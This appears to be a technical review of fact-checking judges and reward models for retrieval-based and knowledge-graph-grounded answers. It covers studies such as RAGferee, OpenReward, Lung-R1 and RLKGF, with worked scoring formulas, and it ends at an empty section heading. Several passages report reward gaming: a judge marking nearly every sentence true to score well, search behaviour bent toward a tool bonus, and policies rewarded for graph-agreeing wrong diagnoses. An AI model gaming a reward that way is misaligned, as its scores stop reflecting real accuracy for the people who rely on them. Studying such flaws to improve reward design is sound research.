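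A larger model doesn't necessarily help when the judge is given evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave judges 300 claims with evidence that fact-checkers had collected. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while a judge from the same family with 27 billion was right on 156. The larger judge declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

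Showing the judge the source did not always help in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and both gains could be due to chance. When Gemini checked translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors it found fell by 7 and 11 percentage points, respectively, if it was shown the original. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the original made Gemini focus on meaning rather than on errors in the wording.

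The study also has weaknesses that affect how far to trust its other figures. All three authors work for Hosho, an AI company that may have a commercial interest in the subject. They wrote down numerical predictions before most of the experiments, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met the threshold, although the results went in the predicted direction for 50. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were written.

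Scoring is also difficult when a judge describes errors in its own words, because each complaint has to be matched to an error that human annotators marked. Kumar and colleagues mostly used a small language model to do the matching. With this method, showing the judge the source raised recall, the share of marked errors that the judge found, from 65% to 91% on answers from retrieval-based assistants. A stricter rule based on quoted text gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. That rule credits a judge for quoting most of an answer even if it misidentifies the error, so the language model's matches are probably more accurate, but nobody checked them by hand. The claim-checking figures don't have this problem because the judge gives a plain verdict in that task.

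### How much of the source

To find out how much text the judge needs, Kumar and colleagues tested it on 166 answers, showing it only the three source sentences closest to each claim. This left 11% of the source. The judge's recall was 0.908, which is 98% of the 0.927 it reached with the full source.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because recall was still 0.870 with those sentences removed and the other 89% left in. Presumably, a judge that finds no support for a claim tends to flag it, and some of the flagged claims are wrong. False alarms are more informative. The judge raised 3.36 per error-free answer with the full source, 3.73 with only the relevant 11%, and nearly three times the full-source number when those sentences were missing. The relevant sentences alone were therefore almost as good as the full source, and they helped mainly by keeping the judge from flagging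 true claims.

Shortening the source can also remove context the judge needs. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested judges on claims in reviews of scientific papers, giving them either the whole paper or retrieved sections. The sections often lacked the context needed for multi-step reasoning or for finding a contradiction. For example, a reviewer's statement that a paper contains no test on real patients is hard to check without reading the whole paper.

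Extra material did less damage than missing material. When Kumar and colleagues hid the true source among two, five or ten irrelevant documents, recall fell from 0.923 to 0.903, 0.887 and 0.873. Tests of question answering from graphs gave similar results. Dai and colleagues saw no large drop when they added neighbouring triples, though they added at most two per entity in each of two rounds. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* found no measurable effect of subgraph size on questions that needed several links. None of these tests used anywhere near the thousands of triples that a two-hop search from a well-connected entity can return.

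The layout of the source had a modest effect. Numbering its sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by half a point. The false-alarm figures come from a single run with only 33 error-free answers, on which the total fell from 111 to 95. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered its balanced accuracy on summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most restatements were accurate.

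Clear instructions on what counts as an error had a larger effect than numbering. They removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer across the input combinations Kumar and colleagues tried with the language-model judge. All of the judge's gain in recall came from the source.

Reward models normally receive the question, but showing it to the judge didn't improve either figure. It seemed to do harm in another test, where the judge had no source and flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and reject any other. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

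### A wrong document

To see what a wrong document does to the verdict, Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one that belonged to a different answer of the same type and was about as long:

| What the judge saw | Share of errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Wrong source | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| True source | 0.923 | 7.5 |

The judge found more errors with the wrong source than with none, but only because it flagged more content overall, whether or not it was correct. Kumar and colleagues write in their design rules that the wrong source increased false accusations without finding more errors, which contradicts their own measurement. The comparison of false alarms is rough, since the 12.4 comes from 100 error-free answers and the 20.9 from 50.

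The judges tested by Pavlíček and colleagues were far more cautious. When the right evidence was removed and only passages collected for other claims were left, these judges and a more elaborate procedure with several roles decided only 7% to 14% of the claims. The difference may be that these judges could reply that there was not enough information, whereas Kumar and colleagues asked for a list of errors, which can easily include claims that the document doesn't mention. Pavlíček and colleagues don't count every decision in this test as a mistake, because a judge may have known the answer from its training.

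The wrong documents in both studies had little to do with the claims. Neither study tested documents that look more relevant, such as a record of a different person with the same name. The judge may be less likely to notice that such a record doesn't apply.

### A correct reference answer

Many developers already have a correct answer for each question in their test data and could show it to the judge. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that this did more harm than good. The reference was a summary of the same article written by a person:

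| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that point to a real error. Showing the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference erased 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. With both texts, the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% with the article alone.

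On questions with a single correct answer, the reference helped. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the background knowledge nor the reference, 0.852 with the knowledge alone, 0.919 with the reference alone, and about 0.90 with both. Kumar and colleagues ran each experiment three times with nearly identical results. However, each used only one dataset and one judge, and they added the second experiment after their planned ones.

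The two tasks differ in how many responses are acceptable. If the question is when workers completed the Averil Lighthouse and the reference is "1968", any other year is wrong. A summary of a long article about the lighthouse has no single correct version. The reference might cover the lighthouse's design while the summary covers its cost. The sentence about cost may be accurate, but the judge flags it because nothing in the reference matches it, even when the article that would support it is also in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues think judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article, but they did not test this explanation.

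Other evidence supports using references on questions with definite answers. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 language models and three people compared 1,994 answers with reference answers. Twenty-seven of the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, or slightly better. Han and colleagues did not test the models without the references, so the study doesn't measure how much the references contributed.

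Comparing a long, open-ended response with one sample answer is harmful in a reward model, because a policy trained on that score would learn to leave out true details that the sample doesn't mention.

### Entailment models as judges

Some judges are entailment models, which are much smaller than chat models. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. These outcomes correspond to the verdicts supported, contradicted and undetermined. *Zero-Shot Fact-Checking with Semantic Triples and Knowledge Graphs* (2023) applies an entailment model to triples by joining their parts into sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Barack Obama was born in USA". Neither sentence says that Hawaii is in the United States, so even this smaller judge needs parametric knowledge to compare them correctly.

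Kumar and colleagues used DeBERTa, an entailment model, to look for errors in answers from retrieval-based assistants. It found only 64% of them when applied to one pair of texts at a time. They then used it to compare claims, source sentences and requirements, and built a graph from the results, with links for support and conflict. An error appears in this graph as a pattern, such as a claim with no supporting sentence.

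On 390 answers from retrieval-based assistants, the graph method found 92.7% of the errors and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, while the language-model judge found 91.5% and raised 7.5. On 200 pairs of summaries, the graph method flagged 96% of the false summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. A good summary rephrases and condenses its source, and the entailment model treated the rephrased sentences as unsupported.

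Training a small model for fact-checking may avoid some of this. On the collection of single claims, the graph method scored 0.621, while MiniCheck, one such model, has a published score of 0.750. The comparison is approximate because Kumar and colleagues used only a sample of the claims. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a version of MiniCheck that received the right evidence scored 0.987 on the ScientistQA question set, where 1 means ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. The paper concludes that checking against reliable evidence, where it exists, is better than the paper's own method, which detects errors without evidence.

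Kumar and colleagues also wrote out the graph as text and gave it to the language-model judge. Recall rose to 0.979, but false alarms rose to 18.4 per error-free answer, 5.5 times as many as with the plain source. This graph links sentences rather than entities, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a judge would handle triples. Nearly all the other material in the study was text, so applying its results to knowledge graphs is an inference. It seems reasonable to expect that a judge needs the few relevant triples more than the whole neighbourhood, but the exact percentages should not carry over.

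### When a model acts on an uninformed judge

Errors in verdicts become more costly when another model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions such as a word limit or a required format. A judge read each response and listed its faults, and the model that wrote the response revised it. An ordinary program then counted how many requirements the new version met:

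| Feedback to the model | Requirements met after one revision |
|---|---|
| Faults listed by a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, only a request to revise | 87% |
| Faults listed by a judge that saw the instruction | 88% |
| Exact list of unmet requirements | 90% |

Before the revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. The uninformed judge's feedback led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that it had already satisfied. When the model was only asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. On a subset of 300 responses, repeating the process lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

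A judge that never sees the instruction is an extreme case. In a follow-up test, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on length and format, and the share still fell by 8 points. On factual questions, where the judge saw the question and lacked only the background knowledge, the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. A plain request to revise gave 74%, so the feedback may not have done any additional harm. When the judge had the background knowledge, Gemini's feedback raised the share by about 1 point and Claude Haiku's by about 16, so access to the facts did not guarantee useful feedback.

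Unlike reinforcement learning, the loop left the model unchanged and used lists of faults instead of scores. Kumar and colleagues also tried a score as feedback. When the judge saw the instruction but passed on only a score from 1 to 5, revision raised the share of requirements met by 3.6 points. Asking for a revision without giving a score raised it by 5.9 points.

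## How a judge turns retrieved facts into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every response, but a judge that compares a response with retrieved facts usually produces output such as a verdict on one claim or a list of errors. The common way to get a score is to split the response into claims, check each claim against the retrieved facts, mark it as supported, contradicted or undetermined, and combine the marks. Some reward models instead learn to output a score directly from the response and the documents. Others write out their reasoning before scoring or run their own searches.

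### Splitting a response into claims

Suppose a user asks when workers completed the Averil Lighthouse, and the response reads "Ilse Marrow, who was born in 1931, designed the lighthouse. Workers completed it in 1958 at a cost of $90,000, and it is the loveliest building on the coast." A judge with the example graph would reach these verdicts:

| Claim | What the graph contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
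| Marrow was born in 1931 | Year of birth: 1931 | Supported |
| Marrow designed the lighthouse | A matching triple | Supported |
| Workers completed it in 1958 | Year of completion: 1968 | Contradicted |
| It cost $90,000 | Nothing about cost | Undetermined |
| It is the loveliest building on the coast | Nothing | None, since this is an opinion |

These verdicts can produce different scores. Two of the four checkable claims are supported, so scoring by the share of supported claims gives 0.50. Subtracting the contradicted claim from the supported ones before dividing by four gives 0.25. Chen and colleagues give no reward if the judge finds any contradiction, so under their rule the response scores 0. The share of supported claims also depends on details that nobody asked for. Without its first sentence, the response would answer the question no worse, but its share would drop from 0.50 to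 0.

FActScore (2023) is the best-known early version of this procedure. Min and colleagues had a language model break each sentence of a biography into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and the score was the share of statements that Wikipedia supported. Checking short statements separately helps when a sentence mixes true and false material. The second sentence of the example contains a wrong date, an undetermined cost and an opinion, and a single mark for the whole sentence would hide most of this.

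Biographies suit the method because nearly every sentence states a fact about one person. Splitting other texts also produces opinions, advice and hypothetical statements. If FActScore counted the remark about the loveliest building as unsupported, the share would fall to 0.40. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims. Its extractor also reads the neighbouring sentences, so that a claim can name its subject instead of using "it". A judge then compares each claim with web search results.

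A share also takes no account of how much a response tells the user, so a response with one safe claim gets full marks. VeriScore corrects for this with a second term. If S is the number of supported claims, n the number of all extracted claims, and K the number that is typical for the kind of question, then

precision = S / n, recall = min(S / K, 1), score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

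With K = 4, a response with one supported claim and no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, and scores 0.40. A response with four supported claims out of five scores 0.89. Favoring the second response makes sense for a biography, but for the lighthouse question, whose whole answer is "1968", it would reward padding.

The splitting step can also introduce errors. From the sentence "Had the council paid, Marrow would have designed a second lighthouse", the splitter might wrongly extract "Marrow designed a second lighthouse", and the judge would then penalise the response for a claim it doesn't contain. Splitting also slows the judge, since a response with 20 claims may need 20 searches and 20 comparisons. Some systems save time by matching triples with an ordinary program instead of a language model.

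### Reward models trained with the documents in view

A preference model can take the retrieved documents as input along with the question and the response, and output one score without judging individual claims. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, but the training pairs have to change. In ordinary comparison data, the better response is often preferred for its style or helpfulness, so training on that data does little to teach the model to use the documents. *RAG-Reward* (2025) addressed this by using a language model to label preference data made for retrieval-based answers.

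In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues built such pairs from MS MARCO, a public collection of about 800,000 search queries with passages that may answer them. They discarded the 38% of queries labelled as having no answer because they considered these too easy to recognise. To find harder unanswerable queries, they looked for ones whose useful passages they could not trace to a full document in a second collection. The text retrieved for these queries was often on topic but lacked the answer, so the correct response was to decline.

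Several open language models then answered a balanced sample of 50,000 queries. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, labelled each answer for relevance to the query and, separately, for factual agreement with the documents. In each pair, the chosen answer had to be both relevant and supported by the documents. The rejected one was either irrelevant, or relevant but unsupported. When the documents did not contain the answer, the chosen response declined to answer and the rejected one attempted to. Coman and colleagues also balanced how often each language model appeared on the winning and losing sides, so that the reward model could not succeed by favouring a particular model's answers. They produced 5,000 pairs and trained on 4,000 of them.

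The main test was ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries to be judged against a given text. In each pair, one response is better because it is faithful to the text, more complete, more concise, or correctly answers or declines to answer. A reward model that outputs scores passes an item if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing would pass about 50% of items.

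| Reward model | Training pairs | All items | Should decline | Faithfulness of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2, 20 billion parameters | 2.4 million | 57.0% | 31.2% | 75.2% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 80,000 | 59.7% | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| RAGferee, 7 billion | 4,000 | 70.0% | 66.4% | 85.2% |
| RAGferee, 24 billion | 4,000 | 75.2% | 81.6% | 87.2% |

Much of the 15.5-point gain over the best older model has little to do with catching false claims, though the gain is large for so few pairs. The older models did worst on conciseness and on questions that the text could not answer, where they usually preferred an attempt to an honest refusal. On faithfulness, the category closest to factual correctness, the best RAGferee model led the best older one by about 10 points for answers and 8 for summaries. All four RAGferee models scored below the best older model on the completeness of summaries.

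The benchmark also includes judges that read both responses and name a winner. They pass an item only if they choose correctly in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with no special training for this task, scored 55.3% under this stricter rule, so its score isn't directly comparable to the best RAGferee model's 75.2%. If each judge either knows the right choice or guesses at random, o1 would have known it on 40% of items and the RAGferee model on 50%. By this rough conversion, o1 would score about 70% under the easier rule, ahead of all the older models in the table.

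When Coman and colleagues trained the same models without the documents, overall accuracy fell to between 52% and 57%. They conclude that preference data alone is not enough. But they also stopped using the factuality label to choose the pairs, so some of the drop may come from the different pairs.

The result was reversed on RAG-RewardBench, another benchmark for retrieval-based answers, where the older models scored 67% to 74% and the RAGferee models only 59% to 63%. Without the documents, the older models scored about 4 points lower and the RAGferee models 3 to 8 points higher. Coman and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's documents, which they consider often irrelevant or unhelpful. They may be right, but real retrievers return unhelpful documents too, and a reward model that performs worse when given them has a weakness. Coman and colleagues have not compared DeepSeek-V3's labels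 with human judgements or used the reward models to train a policy.

### Judging agreement before truth

A model trained to prefer answers that match the documents will also prefer answers that repeat the documents' mistakes. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, try to avoid this by having the judge mark each sentence twice. The judge first decides whether the sentence agrees with the documents, then writes a short reason, and finally decides whether the sentence is true.

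They illustrate the need for two marks with a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The retrieved document correctly gives 1949 as the publication year, but the answer says he wrote the book that year, when he wrote it in 1948. A judge trained only to mark the answer as wrong might learn that the document is false, when the mistake was treating the publication year as the year of writing.

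The training data came from Tencent's search engine and consists of 84,068 sentences in Chinese from answers to 1,919 queries. One group of annotators marked whether each sentence agreed with the documents. A separate annotator then checked whether it was true, using web searches and reference works where necessary, and wrote down the reason. Ma and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reproduce the two marks and the reason, and called it the Thinking-supervised Reward Model. They compared it with simpler versions on 9,254 sentences from 214 other queries:

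| What the reward model learned to produce | F1 on false sentences | Worst answer found |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| A truth mark for each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| An agreement mark, then a truth mark | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| An agreement mark, a reason, then a truth mark | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

F1 here combines precision and recall on false sentences the way VeriScore's formula does. Only 12% of the test sentences were false, so a judge that flagged every sentence would get an F1 of 0.22, and even the best version does not score far above that. Most of the improvement came from judging sentences instead of whole answers. The agreement mark on its own added almost nothing, and the written reason added a little more. Ma and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences.

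Reinforcement learning, the final training stage, succeeded only after a change to its reward. When the model earned points only for correctly marking sentences true or false, it became worse at finding false sentences than it had been before this stage. Since 87% of the sentences in the data were true, it could score well by marking nearly every sentence true. Adding extra points for catching a false sentence and a penalty for missing one reversed the decline.

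The judge marks faithfulness and truth separately, so it can reject a sentence that a document supports. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a document claimed that China's E-Commerce Law entitles buyers to three to ten times the purchase price if the seller never delivers. The judge marked the sentence that repeated this as faithful but false, because the law sets no such ratio. The judge can also accept a true sentence that a document contradicts, but the paper's example doesn't show this, because the documents only lacked a figure for the calories in ham sausage. The published scores don't separate the cases where faithfulness and truth differ, so it is unclear how often the judge gets them right. To overrule a document, it has to rely on its parametric knowledge, which can also be wrong.

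### Judges that decide what to look up

In all these designs, a retriever selects the facts before the judge begins. A judge can instead run its own searches. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Themis, built on the open language model Vicuna-7B. Themis generates reasoning about whether it needs a tool, then calls one, processes the result, writes a rationale and outputs a score. Its seven tools included a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a weather service, Wikipedia and Google search.

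Li and colleagues trained Themis on 13,604 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. GPT-4 generated the example tool calls and many of the bad answers. They combined the usual loss for ranking pairs with a loss for reproducing the written steps. On 1,469 test questions, Themis ranked the pair correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a plain reward model built from the same language model.

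The average hides large differences between tools:

| Tool | Plain reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100% |
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |

The tools hardly helped with looking up facts. Wikipedia added less than a point and Google search made the judge worse, although a version trained only on the Google questions beat its plain counterpart by 76.1% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that the Google questions, many of which came from Reddit, overlapped with other parts of the data and confused the model. Unlike a weather service, which returns one clear answer, a web search returns text that the judge still has to interpret.

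*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to long responses. Its judge, OpenRM, reads a question and two responses, and can search Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. It reads the results, reasons about them, searches again if necessary, and names the better response. If two searches find nothing useful, it is instructed to stop searching and decide anyway.

Reliable comparisons of long responses are expensive, so Hu and colleagues generated theirs. A language model wrote a question based on a document and answered it both with and without the document. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one, which gave them 27,000 training pairs without human labels. During reinforcement learning, the judge received a point for choosing the better answer and up to half a point more for using suitable tools, but only if its choice was right. The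 judge stopped searching when there was no bonus, and searched far too much when it could get the bonus even after a wrong choice.

The next table gives average accuracy on new pairs about Wikipedia subjects, science and medicine. RM-R1 is a reward model that reasons before it judges but cannot search.

| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
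| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 54.2% | – |
| RM-R1 trained on OpenRM's data | 68.0% | – |
| OpenRM, 7 billion parameters | – | 91.3% |

The gap between OpenRM and much larger models may not reflect a difference in fact-checking ability, because the test pairs were made the same way as the training pairs. A judge could learn to recognise which response was written using a document without checking any facts. In one published example, a response opens by saying that the information provided does not discuss the subject, so a judge could tell the two responses apart before any search. RM-R1 gained almost 14 points from the same training data without search, so at least some of what a judge learns from the pairs is visible in the responses themselves.

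OpenRM averaged 78.5% on two existing benchmarks with different kinds of pairs, compared with 70.5% for RM-R1. It was only 0.4 points ahead of RRM-7B, another reasoning judge, which was trained on about 15 times as much data. These benchmarks mostly test general quality, so the results provide little evidence about how well the judges check facts.

A judge can run a search and still not check the claims that need checking. In an example from Hu and colleagues, OpenRM compared two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture, one of which mentioned a New Year's soup of supposedly Ottoman origin. OpenRM searched for foreign influences in general and found material about Slavic ones. It then chose the answer with the soup, citing the Ottoman influence on food as one of that answer's concrete details. The detail may be true, but the search results OpenRM described didn't confirm it.

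### Grading a diagnosis against a graph

In *Lung-R1*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a complete formula for a reward based on a knowledge graph. They train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to diagnose lung diseases from patients' records. Their graph contains 59,038 entities, such as diseases, symptoms, drugs and examinations, and 164,308 links between them.

When they prepare training examples, Zeng and colleagues match the findings in a patient's record to entities in the graph, add the neighbourhoods of these entities and of the correct diagnosis, and write out the result as text. For an invented patient with a fever and a cough, whose correct diagnosis is severe pneumonia, the written-out graph might include:

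- (pneumonia, has symptom, cough)
- (pneumonia, has symptom, fever)
- (chest CT, helps diagnose, pneumonia)
- (tuberculosis, has symptom, cough)
- (tuberculosis, has symptom, night sweats)
- (chest CT, helps diagnose, tuberculosis)

The response to be scored contains a chain of reasoning and a final diagnosis, and the reward has three parts:

diagnosis = s / 5

graph agreement = (fully supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

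relation consistency = valid relation steps / all relation steps

reward = 0.50 × diagnosis + 0.25 × graph agreement + 0.25 × relation consistency

The mark s rates, from 0 to 5, how well the final diagnosis matches the correct one. A relation step is one link that the reasoning relies on, and it is valid if it has the right type and direction. A response that reverses a link, for example by treating a disease as a symptom of something it causes, loses points on its relation steps.

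Suppose a response makes four claims about pneumonia: it causes coughing, it causes a raised temperature, a chest CT helps to diagnose it, and it causes joint pain. Its diagnosis is pneumonia. The graph fully supports the claims about coughing and the CT, so each scores 1. "Raised temperature" is a synonym for fever, which the formula counts as partial support, so that claim scores 0.5. The graph has nothing on joint pain, so that claim scores 0. Graph agreement is (2 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. Three of the four relation steps are valid, which gives 0.75. The diagnosis leaves out that the pneumonia is severe, so a judge might give it 4 out of 5, or 0.80.

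The reward is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.74. Two other responses to the same case are worth comparing with it:

| Response | Diagnosis | Graph agreement | Relation consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, with mostly supported reasoning | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Tuberculosis, with fully supported reasoning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Severe pneumonia, with no supported reasoning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

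The second response says that tuberculosis causes coughing and night sweats and that a chest CT helps to diagnose it. These claims agree with the graph, so the response scores 0.50 even if the judge gives the diagnosis no marks. The graph describes diseases in general and doesn't show which disease this patient has. The third response, which reaches the right diagnosis, also scores 0.50.

How much this matters depends on the other responses to the same case. The training algorithm has the model write several responses to each case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If another response has the right diagnosis and decent reasoning, the tuberculosis response will probably fall below the average. If all of them are wrong, training makes the one that agrees best with the graph more likely.

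Two details of the formula are also questionable. An unsupported link, such as the one between pneumonia and joint pain, lowers both graph agreement and relation consistency, so the two parts partly measure the same thing. The half mark for synonyms also penalises correct medical statements that use different words. Such differences are common in this field. Zeng and colleagues examined 232 mismatches between their models' diagnoses and the correct ones, and 83 were equivalent terms, such as "pulmonary infection" for "pneumonia".

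The reward barely raised the scores for diagnoses. On 300 patient records, five language models graded the 14-billion-parameter model's diagnoses from 0 to 5. The average was 3.77 for the original model, 4.3575 after supervised training on worked examples, and 4.3583 after reinforcement learning with the graph reward. Answers to general questions about lung disease improved more, from 4.298 to 4.416. Accuracy on 250 multiple-choice questions rose from 67.2% to 67.6%, which is one more correct answer. Zeng and colleagues did not test the three parts of the reward separately, so how much the graph contributed to these small gains is unknown.

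### Supported, but not an answer

The tuberculosis response doesn't provide what was asked for, like the accurate description of a blue phone case for a shopper who wanted a red one. If the question is when workers completed the Averil Lighthouse, the response "The Averil Lighthouse stands in Port Averil, and Ilse Marrow designed it" gets a perfect score from FActScore's formula. The judge therefore needs to assess relevance separately, using the question as well as the record.

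Designers have built this judgement into different parts of their systems. Coman and colleagues build it into the training data, where an irrelevant answer loses even if all its claims are true. Lung-R1 uses the mark for the diagnosis, which is possible because each case has a known correct answer. For open questions, which often have no such answer, Ma and colleagues use a second reward model. It compares each new answer with an earlier one whose sentences the first model had all marked as true, and adds points if the new answer is more useful.

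An answer can pass a factual check and still not be useful. Ma and colleagues' instructions for grading usefulness include an example of a flawed answer that describes national policy when the question was about local policy. Each sentence may be accurate and well supported, but the user still doesn't learn which rules apply.

In a test of the combined reward, GPT-4.1 graded the trained policy's answers to 94 difficult queries. The original policy gave 48 answers with no false sentence. Training on the factual reward alone raised this to 50, and adding the usefulness reward raised it to 59. Compared with the original policy's answers, those from the policy trained on both rewards were more useful for 43 queries and less useful for 20. With the factual reward alone, the counts were 33 and 27. These differences are uncertain with only 94 queries, but they suggest that adding a separate reward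 for usefulness need not reduce accuracy.

Designers must also choose how to combine relevance with support. Ma and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both add the parts, so a high mark for one can make up for a low mark for the other. Multiplying them prevents this. If Lung-R1's reward were the diagnosis mark times (0.50 + 0.25 × graph agreement + 0.25 × relation consistency), the tuberculosis response would score 0 instead of 0.50, while the correct diagnosis with unsupported reasoning would still score 0.50. OpenRM's training reward uses a similar condition, since the judge gets credit for its searches only when its final choice is right. The drawback is that every response in a group may have the wrong diagnosis on a hard case, and the policy would then learn nothing from that case because all the responses would score 0.

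## Scoring a response with the knowledge graph itself

Lung-R1 takes half of its reward from a graph, and other designs take nearly all of it from one. In these designs, a program finds the entities that a response mentions and computes a score from the graph, so no language model has to read the response and weigh the evidence. This takes little compute, and confident wording has little effect on the score. However, the program may use only a small part of the response, such as one disease name or a list of matching words.

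### Following links from symptoms to a disease

*RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains small language models to name a patient's disease from a description of the symptoms. Its knowledge graph has only one kind of link, (disease, causes, symptom). For each question, a program builds a smaller graph from the patient's symptoms, every disease linked to at least one of them, and the other symptoms of those diseases. The program scores every disease in this smaller graph as a possible answer, and the policy receives the score of the disease that its response names.

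Half of the method is a random walk that starts at one of the patient's symptoms. At each step, the walk follows a link with probability c or jumps back to the starting symptom with probability 1 − c. The long-run share of time at each entity satisfies

w = c · A · w + (1 − c) · e

where w lists the shares, A holds the probabilities of moving from one entity to another, and e puts all the weight on the starting symptom. A disease with a high share has a strong connection to that symptom. Yan and colleagues set c to 0.7.

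Suppose the graph links pneumonia to cough and fever, and tuberculosis to cough and night sweats. The patient has a fever and a cough. If all links have the same weight, the walk from fever spends 34% of its time at pneumonia and 7% at tuberculosis. The walk from cough spends 21% at each, so pneumonia scores higher only because of the fever.

The other half is a graph convolutional network, a neural network that repeatedly blends the numbers describing each entity with those of its neighbours. After two rounds, the program measures how similar each disease is to each of the patient's symptoms. It converts the results of both halves into shares that add up to 1 across the diseases, and combines them:

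R = μ · Rs + (1 − μ) · Rp

Rs comes from the network and Rp from the random walk. The paper presents μ as learned, but Yan and colleagues got better results with a small fixed value, which gives the walk most of the weight. Removing either score lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 to 2.7 points, depending on the dataset.

This reward doesn't use the correct diagnosis. If the graph favours the wrong disease, the policy learns to name it. The program also ignores the explanation, so a response that names pneumonia for an absurd reason gets the same reward as one that names it for a good reason.

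Yan and colleagues compared the reward with AI feedback, in which GPT-4o-mini picks the better of several responses and an ordinary reward model learns from its picks. They trained seven models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on four collections of Chinese medical dialogues:

| Dataset | Diseases | Average lead over AI feedback | Best policy trained on the graph reward | Graph's own top choice |
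|---|---|---|---|---|
| MZ | 4 | 8.4 points | 62.7% | 68.5% |
| DXY | 5 | 10.7 points | 73.1% | 82.5% |
| GMD | 12 | 5.7 points | 71.1% | 79.1% |
| MED-D | 20 | 2.1 points | 38.0% | 80.5% |

The 2.1-point lead is the average of the published results for the seven models. The paper's text gives 1.21, probably because of a copying error.

The averages depend heavily on a few poor results for AI feedback. About half of the graph reward's lead on DXY comes from one model, Qwen1.5-4B. AI feedback lowered its accuracy from 40.0% to 31.4%, while the graph reward raised it to 68.9%. When Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open model, replaced GPT-4o-mini in picking the better responses, AI feedback raised the same policy's accuracy to 62.5%.

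The last column of the table shows that choosing the disease with the highest graph score was more accurate than any of the trained policies, by more than 40 points on MED-D. This result is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the method, because anyone who needed only a diagnosis from these lists would do better to use the graph directly. Yan and colleagues suggest that the scores of different diseases move closer together as the number of diseases grows, which would give the policy a weaker signal.

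The gains from training on the graph reward carried over to another dataset. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with it on GMD, reached 61.2% accuracy on DXY, compared with 45.3% before training and 36.8% after supervised training on GMD. Both datasets suited the method because the graph covered their symptoms and diseases. With a general Chinese medical graph that contained only 53% of the relevant links, accuracy on DXY was 52%.

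### Comparing two graphs

If a reference graph exists for each question, a program can compare it with a graph of the whole response. *Kongzi* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about Chinese history. The method extracts people, places, dates and relations from the response and builds a graph from them. An embedding function then converts this graph and an expert-checked reference graph into vectors. One part of the reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The other parts are terms for logical coherence, format and repetition.

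Yang and colleagues intend the reward to penalize reversed relations and events in the wrong order. Whether it does depends on the embedding function. A function that mainly reflects which people and places appear would produce nearly the same embedding for "Liu Bang defeated Xiang Yu" and "Xiang Yu defeated Liu Bang". Yang and colleagues don't test this.

After reinforcement learning, accuracy on a multiple-choice history test rose from 59.4% to 71.2% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 87.6% to 90.4% for one with 7 billion. Yang and colleagues did not train a version without the graph term, so how much of the gain came from that term is unknown.

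### Counting the names on a path

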